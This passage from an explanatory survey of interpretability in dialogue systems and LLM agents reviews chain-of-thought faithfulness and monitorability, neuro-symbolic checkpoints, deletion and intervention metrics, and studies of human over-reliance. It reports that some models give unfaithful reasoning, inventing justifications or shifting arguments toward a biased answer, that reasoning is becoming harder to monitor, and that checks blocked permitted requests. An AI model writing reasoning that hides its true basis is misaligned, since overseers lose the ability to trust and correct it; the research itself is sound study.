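- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

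| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The last three are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their rates are very low, but the lowest one, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget, makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the model declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a much larger budget, it declined less often and sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no, so its rate rose a little.

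Changing a question's wording might also change which facts a model recalls, which would make its answers inconsistent without making its reasoning dishonest. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that this could explain some pairs. In 18% of the unfaithful pairs, though, the typical model changed its argument but recalled the same facts. Probes could also partly predict the model's bias toward one answer from its hidden states before it had written any reasoning.

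The test can miss unfaithful reasoning too. A model that gives consistent answers could still reach them in a way its text doesn't describe, so a rate of 0.04% doesn't mean that 99.96% of the explanations are faithful.

In a customer-service agent, invented facts should be easier to catch, because the developer can compare the reasoning with the tool log. If the customer booked 30 hours ago according to the reasoning but 21 hours ago according to the log, there is an error. Changes in argument between conversations are harder to spot. An agent might refuse one customer a refund under the 24-hour rule and grant another a refund as a gesture of goodwill, and each decision would look reasonable to someone who read only that conversation.

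The researchers found a different flaw in the written reasoning when they used 215 competition mathematics problems. In one of these problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, found that they didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

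Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for finding unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. An auditor who reads "I have verified the customer's eligibility" should therefore check the tool log for the eligibility lookup. If it is missing, the auditor has good reason to reopen the case.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The tests above examine text the model has written, but a model may not need to write out its reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

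In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can solve more problems without writing out steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect.

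Written reasoning may be a less reliable guide to how a model reached its answer in customer service than in mathematics. A model probably needs to write out the steps of a long proof, but it can easily compare two dates without writing anything down. The sentence about the 24-hour rule may therefore have played no part in the refund decision, even if it is true.

### Readable checkpoints inside the model

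One response, which Yang (2026) argues for in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, is to build readable steps into the computation itself. (Xiaocong Yang is not the Yang behind NS-Dial.) He calls a model generatively interpretable if, as it computes an output, it produces intermediate values, or checkpoints, that meet two conditions. People must be able to understand each value without a separate decoding tool, and the rest of the computation must depend on it, so that changing the value changes what follows.

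Yang illustrates the idea with a refund request. The system computes the refund amount as an explicit value, which an auditor can inspect or correct before the system acts on it. He chooses this step because a mistake in the amount would be expensive for the company.

A chain of thought doesn't meet Yang's definition. A language model runs one complete computation for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reader sees only the output. An auditor can reject a bad sentence but can't tell which part of the computation produced it. Yang adds that the sentences do not faithfully reflect that computation, citing Arcuschin and colleagues among others.

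Arcuschin and colleagues found that most chains of thought remain faithful, which supports a weaker claim. Yang's first point also depends on what counts as one computation. There is nothing to read within a single token, but a refund takes hundreds of tokens and several tool calls. The model receives its own earlier text as input, so that text can affect later steps, and a monitor can read it before the agent calls `cancel_reservation`. However, there is no guarantee that later steps depend on the text.

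Yang does not want every part of the model to be readable, because that would limit how many concepts it can store. A network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others. If every direction had to stand for only one concept, a network with 1,000 dimensions could hold about 1,000. He would therefore keep most of the model as it is and add a limited number of checkpoints. A single checkpoint would not be enough, because it could not show which of several steps had gone wrong.

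His paper contains no experiment, and he names three obstacles:

- **Nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a language model can discuss.** The Cyc project tried to write one by hand from the 1980s onwards. Yang suggests merging the many symbol systems that already exist for separate fields.
- **Existing designs for joining networks to symbols mostly follow a fixed workflow for one task.** A more general workflow tends to be too simple.
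- **Designers have to decide which knowledge belongs in which part.** Exact rules suit symbols, while judgements of similarity suit networks.

The first two obstacles are smaller for a booking system, which has a limited set of tasks and already stores its facts in named fields. The third is harder to avoid. "Within 24 hours" is an exact rule, but deciding whether "I'm too ill to travel" counts as a medical reason requires judgement. Even a well-placed checkpoint could take on the wrong meaning during training, as symbols do in reasoning shortcuts.

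*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more modest option that is already available, Faithful CoT, which divides the work as Rajasekharan and colleagues' restaurant concierge does. A language model translates the question into Python or a logic language, and ordinary software runs the result, so only the translation stays opaque.

### The case for imperfect reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should monitor written reasoning in addition to using other safeguards. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will escape notice, but every known method of oversight has gaps. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning is fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

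The alternatives to written reasoning are not clearly better. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and express much less. NS-Dial's chains have both limitations, because a printed triple may not be a stored fact and a chain can't represent "the cheapest hotel". In *Would this change your answer?*, tools that inspect a model's hidden states gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. That held for Qwen3-8B, a small model, even with its reasoning switched on.

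Explicit checks can also make an agent worse at handling legitimate requests. When Kang and colleagues ran the airline tasks with ToolGuard's generated checks, the agent handled forbidden requests correctly in 96.9% of attempts, up from 86.5%, but its success on permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Either the checks blocked some valid changes or the agent often failed to recover after a block.

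The greatest advantage of written reasoning is that it can include information that the designer of a schema didn't anticipate. For example, a model can write that the customer has mentioned a death in the family, that the policy doesn't cover this, and that a human should decide. This text may be incomplete, but it gives a supervisor information that the reservation database has no field for.

The refund rule needs no such flexibility. Code can check whether a booking was made less than 24 hours ago or is insured, and refuse the `cancel_reservation` call if neither is true. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends such hard controls outside the model. The model would still have to work out which reservation the customer means, and whether they want a refund or just a different flight. The reasoning text might help a developer see why the model misunderstood, and asking the customer to confirm before cancelling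 would catch many of those mistakes.

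## How is the interpretability of a dialogue model measured?

Developers describe hand-written rules, reasoning chains and agents' written thoughts alike as interpretable. Comparing them requires some kind of measurement. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that the field largely relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three kinds:

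- **Application-grounded** evaluation has real users do the real task. For example, a booking company's engineers might repair live faults with and without the system's traces.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as reading a trace and predicting the system's next action.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a proxy, such as the length of a list of rules, and assumes that it reflects what people would understand.

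Proxies save the time and expense of experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once such experiments have validated that class of model. They also accept proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), language researchers rarely evaluate explanations on real tasks because doing so takes so long.

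Dialogue researchers have mostly used the two cheaper kinds of evaluation, proxy measures and simplified human tasks. The homogeneity score for DI-VAE's codes is a proxy measure. Crowd workers did a simplified task when they checked whether sentences fitted the codes' names. NS-Dial's human ratings belong to none of the three kinds, because the raters judged only the replies.

Another common practice is to print a few chosen examples. Shayanfar and colleagues do this for CoDial and label the examples "cherry-picked". In one, a bank customer gives an account number and PIN but no name. CoDial asks for the name, while a rival system that lets a language model choose the action moves on to the details of the fraud. An example like this is a good way to show what a trace looks like, but it doesn't show how often the traces make sense, because a system whose traces made sense in only one dialogue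 out of ten would still provide 20 good examples from a test set of 200.

### Comparing the path with a human's

One proxy is whether the system's chain of facts matches one that a person chose. Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *OpenDialKG*, collected 15,673 conversations about films, books, sports and music for this purpose. Two crowd workers chatted, and after the opening message, whoever was replying saw a list of facts related to what had just come up, each one or two links away in a knowledge graph of about 1.2 million facts. The worker picked the most natural ones and wrote a reply around them, so the dataset records a path through the graph for the reply.

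In one conversation, the workers discuss the novelist Lauren Oliver and her book *Vanishing Girls*. The human path goes from that book to its author and then to another of her books, *Requiem*. Moon and colleagues' system, DialKG Walker, follows the same two relations but ends at *Annabel*.

The main score depends on the entity at the end of the path, not the path itself, so a path that ends at a different entity from the human's counts as a miss. A system that reached the human's entity, such as *Requiem*, by an absurd path would get full credit. DialKG Walker's first choice matched the human's entity 13.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the best competing model.

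Moon and colleagues also had raters choose the most appropriate paths for continuing 250 dialogues. DialKG Walker produced the top choice in 38.6% of cases, compared with 31.5% for the next best system. This shows that the model's paths suit the conversation, but not how much those paths contributed to its choice of entity, which also depends on a separate relevance score.

Path agreement should work better for bookings, where fewer replies are acceptable. The reference chain for Cityroom has three triples. If a system prints four triples, two of which are in the reference, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, for an F1 of 0.57. The score would penalise a system for taking a different but valid route through the KB. It would also reward a system that imitates human chains without using them, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

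### Deleting the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two proxies for faithfulness. They apply to explanations that pick out part of the input, which the researchers call a rationale. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer given the full input x, and let r be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

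A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because the rationale on its own supports the answer almost as well as the full input. (The name is confusing, since a lower score is better.)

Suppose two systems recommend Cityroom and print the same three-fact chain. One relies on the chain, while the other recommends Cityroom because it learned in training that the hotel is popular. The table shows invented probabilities for Cityroom. The user's request is the same throughout, and deleting the chain leaves Cityroom's price and star rating in the KB.

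| | Relies on the chain | Favours Cityroom anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Full KB | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KB without the chain | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Chain alone | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Sufficiency alone would favour the wrong system, because a system that always recommends Cityroom will still do so when it receives only the chain. Comprehensiveness distinguishes the two systems here, but it can fail when the KB contains the same information twice. If Cityroom's entry also included an address in Leichhardt, deleting the chain might barely change a system's output even if the system had used the chain.

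DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rationales for comparison. The table gives their results for film reviews, averaged over several amounts of deleted text. LIME repeatedly removes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effects.

| How the method chose important words | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
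| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Among the three real methods, the ranking by agreement with people is the reverse of the ranking by comprehensiveness. The two rankings don't always conflict, as LIME came first on both measures in two of the other six datasets. But because they can differ, a researcher can't use agreement with human highlights in place of testing the model.

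Developers can also game the deletion scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when part of the input is missing and changes the model's output. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of random rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2. A milder form of this problem could occur without any gaming. If a network was never trained on a KB with missing facts, its confidence might drop after a deletion just because the input is unfamiliar.

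### Explaining a whole reply

DeYoung and colleagues' formulas assume a single answer with a single probability, whereas a dialogue system produces a sequence of words. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore used perplexity, which rises as a model finds a reply less likely. Their two scores are equivalent to:

necessity = perplexity of the reply without r / perplexity of the reply with the full input

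sufficiency = perplexity of the reply given r alone

Averaging over the whole reply can hide a large effect on an important word. For example, removing "Leichhardt" from the request might lower the probability of "Cityroom" in the reply "Cityroom is a nice one there" from 0.8 to 0.1 without affecting the other five words. The hotel's name would be eight times less likely, but the necessity score would be only the sixth root of 8, or 1.41. For a booking system, scoring only the entities would make more sense.

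Tuan and colleagues tested their explanation method, LERG, on everyday chat. Crowd workers saw only the 20% of words in a message that a method ranked most important, and tried to pick the right reply out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They chose correctly 56.0% of the time with the best version of LERG, 36.2% with random words and 34.8% with words chosen by attention.

This study treated the human-written reply as the correct one, and LERG also explains the probability the model assigns to that reply, not why the model produced its own. The researchers chose this approach because a generated reply is only one of many possible samples, and errors build up as the model writes it. But a developer usually wants to understand the errors. If the system recommended the Gonville Hotel instead of Cityroom, knowing which words would have supported Cityroom would not help much.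 The developer could instead run the same calculation on the system's actual reply.

### Editing one slot in 200 turns

An intervention test is closer to what developers do when they debug. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the area in the belief state determines which hotel a system recommends:

1. Collect 200 turns in which the user has asked for a hotel in a particular area.
2. In each belief state, replace the area with another one that has a hotel in the KB. Avoid any area that the original reply already fits.
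3. Rerun the database search and generate a new reply, leaving the user's words as they were.
4. Count the replies that recommend a hotel in the new area.

The system's original replies were not all consistent with its belief state, so the table of invented results separates the two groups.

| Reply after the edit | Original reply fitted the belief state | Original reply did not fit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
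| Fits the new area | 116 | 8 | 124 |
| Recommends the same hotel as before | 34 | 20 | 54 |
| Recommends something else | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Overall, 62% of the replies changed to match the edit, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The share was 72.5% among the 160 turns where the system had originally followed its belief state.

For the 34 unchanged replies in that group, the network probably took the area from the user's message rather than the belief state. The developer can check this by reversing the test, changing the area in the message while keeping the belief state fixed. If a reply uses the new area, the network got it without the belief state.

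The test also needs a control. If the system samples its words at random, some replies will change even without an edit, so the developer should rerun the same 200 turns unedited and count the replies that change.

A strict pipeline would score close to 100% on this test even if its belief states were usually wrong, because the test measures only whether the reply follows them. The test also covers only one slot, the area. A system could always recommend a hotel in the recorded area and still choose among four matching hotels for reasons nobody can see.

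Reasoning chains are harder to edit. NS-Dial computes with vectors and prints the word nearest to each one. If a developer replaces Palm_Lawn with Chadstone, the system has to use Chadstone's stored vector in place of the one its engine predicted. The result shows what the engine does with the new vector, but not whether "Palm_Lawn" described the old one well.

Some published experiments come close to an intervention test. When Shayanfar and colleagues gave CoDial correct belief states, its Success score on MultiWOZ rose by 20.7 points, so the states clearly affect its performance. But they didn't count how many individual replies changed to match those states, which a developer would need to know.

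### What three people thought of CoDial

None of these proxies can show whether anyone understands a trace. Shayanfar and colleagues asked three graduate students about this. The students had a general knowledge of computer science or engineering but had never used CoDial or Colang, the language its programs are written in. They received $20 an hour and knew that their answers would contribute to a publication.

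Each student looked at 50 randomly chosen conversation turns, along with the conversation so far and the state and reply from each of two systems, CoDial and SAM. SAM is a neural network that uses a flow chart as part of its input but has no readable program. Shayanfar and colleagues would have preferred to compare CoDial with a newer system, but they could not reproduce its published results.

| Question | CoDial | SAM | Tie |
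|---|---|---|---|
| Which response makes more sense given the conversation? | 70.7% | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| Which response makes more sense given the dialogue flow? | 68.7% | 6.1% | 25.2% |
| How easy is the output to understand, from 1 to 5? | 4.27 | 2.46 | |

The students also saw a sample of CoDial's code and rated their confidence that they could fix the system when its response didn't make sense. The average was 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately confident".

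Shayanfar and colleagues present all this as an evaluation of interpretability, but the preference votes measure the quality of the replies. CoDial also scores higher than SAM at choosing actions on STAR, so its replies would probably win the votes even if nobody could read its program.

The ease ratings are more relevant. The difference of 1.8 points is large and statistically significant, so these three students found CoDial's output easier to follow. However, they had just judged which system gave the better reply, and a sensible reply may seem easier to understand. One way to check would be to compare the ease ratings for the about 36 of 150 judgements in which the students called the replies a tie.

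The wording of the scale is also a problem. A score of 5 meant it was very easy to understand "how the system arrived at the state shown". In CoDial, a language model fills in the slots in that state, so the students were partly rating a step that the program does not explain.

The questions named both systems, so the students knew which system had produced each output. With only three students, even a significant difference can't show that other people would agree. All three had a technical background, but CoDial is meant for designers who can't program. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how accessible the system is to such users remains an open problem.

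The students rated their confidence only after seeing the 50 turns, so the rating can't support the paper's suggestion that they gained confidence by seeing faulty outputs. They also never tried to fix anything. The study shows that three technically trained people felt they understood CoDial better than SAM, but it doesn't show that their understanding was correct.

### Predicting what the system will do

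A stricter test measures simulatability, which is whether people can predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 trained undergraduates and two small classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They studied the same examples again with explanations added and predicted the new cases again, so any average improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

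Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, a student could have scored well just by giving the correct answer every time.

Only two of the five types of explanation clearly improved accuracy. LIME raised it by 11.3 percentage points on the income data, and explanations that compared the input with a similar known example raised it by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test. The margins of error were around nine points or more, so the study could have missed smaller benefits.

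The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, but these ratings did not predict whether they got the answer right. On film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A combination of four explanation types was among the highest rated, but it raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. CoDial's 4.27 for ease of understanding is a similar kind of rating, so it is weak evidence that people could predict what CoDial will do.

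A counterfactual test would suit the airline agent that wrote, "The customer booked less than 24 hours ago, so a refund is allowed." People would read this sentence and then predict what the agent would do if the booking were 45 hours old and uninsured. Most would presumably predict a refusal. If the agent tends to agree to everything, their prediction would be wrong, and people who had not seen the sentence might predict better.

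People taking a forward test must not see the log entry for the turn they are predicting, since an entry such as "ask for departure city" reveals the answer. At least half of the turns should be ones where the system made a mistake, because anyone who has booked a flight can guess what a competent agent would do next, even without understanding the system.

Researchers have tried to save money by having language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. On several datasets, its simulators scored above 0.7 without any explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. The model being simulated was right on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator also has to reproduce at least 40% of the model's errors,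 presumably because the same cases are difficult for both.

Adding explanations changed these simulators' predictions very little. Researchers can replace the names of the answers with labels such as Class_1 to stop the simulators from doing the task themselves. But Poché and colleagues found that the highest-scoring "explanation" then only stated which answer each label stood for, and revealed nothing about how the model worked. They recommend including such a trivial explanation as a baseline, testing on more of the model's errors and using several simulators.

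### Do explanations make people trust wrong answers?

An explanation can also make a person's decisions worse. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect AI prediction and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. It cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar effect in decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only the suggestion were wrong 66% of the time, while those who also saw written reasoning were wrong 75% of the time. For crowd workers, the error rates were 76% and 80%. Highlighting the relevant text instead had no notable effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance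 and sometimes increase it by making the output seem more authoritative.

One reason may be that people often miss flaws in reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI model about an image and a short scenario, along with the model's chain of reasoning. The researchers had inserted errors into most of the chains. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

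| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| No error inserted | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were much harder to notice than contradictions or inventions. The 39.4% may be an overestimate, since 15.5% of participants reported an error when there was none. People's trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict. A confident tone cut the odds that participants would report an error by about 40% but did not affect their reported trust in the system.

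Moral judgements are a hard case because there is often no fact to check, whereas a customer can look up a hotel on a map. On the other hand, Park and colleagues asked people whether there was an error, which a booking site wouldn't do. Missing steps are also a problem for customer-service agents, as in the near-misses where an agent cancelled a booking without checking its date. An explanation that left out the date check might look fine to the customer.

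It is less clear how much of this applies to the traces in task-oriented dialogue systems, because customers don't usually see them. CoDial sends the customer a filled-in template and does not show its variables or code. The people who rated its traces had technical training. The experiments on over-reliance are therefore most relevant to a company that plans to show customers a reason for each recommendation. Engineers reading a log could make similar mistakes, but they have more time and can check the database.

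In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a conversational model whose answers contained planted misinformation, and the researchers measured how much of it ended up in the participants' final work. A dialogue researcher could adapt this method to hotel booking by including some recommendations in the wrong district and counting how many people book those hotels with and without a printed chain.

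### A battery of tests

Each of these measures can give a good score to a system that is not interpretable. A claim of interpretability would therefore need several tests, run on a whole test set or a random sample of it.

| Test | How to run it | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Check the record | Compare every printed fact with the KB or tool log | The trace contains facts that nobody stored or lookups that never happened |
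| Compare the steps | Label the right steps for a few hundred turns | Many right answers come with wrong steps |
| Delete the evidence | Remove the facts in the chain, then remove the same number of random facts | Both deletions have about the same effect |
| Edit a step | Change one step and rerun, then change the user's words and hold the step fixed | Replies don't follow the edited step, or they follow the words instead |
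| Predict the next action | Give people the conversation with or without earlier traces, including many turns where the system fails | The traces don't improve their predictions |
| Offer wrong answers | Have customers accept or reject right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations | Customers accept more wrong recommendations when they see explanations |
| Repair faults | Have developers fix planted faults with and without the traces | The traces don't help them fix more faults or save time |

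The tests needed depend on the claim. A company that shows its traces only to engineers can skip the test with customers, but one that shows customers a reason for each recommendation needs it, even if the reasons are completely faithful. An auditor would care most about the first four tests, which establish whether the record is accurate and whether it determined what the system did.

Those four tests also require the fewest resources. They need only the system, its data, some computer time and labels for the steps. The repair test requires the most resources, but it is the only one in the table that uses a real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much an explanation written by a person would help, so a third group of developers could get a colleague's notes instead of the trace.

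Shayanfar and colleagues could run a repair test using the less structured version of their program for changing a taxi ride, which submits the request too early if the customer begins by describing the change. They could give this program to designers who don't write code, describe the complaint a customer might make, and measure how many find the faulty step.
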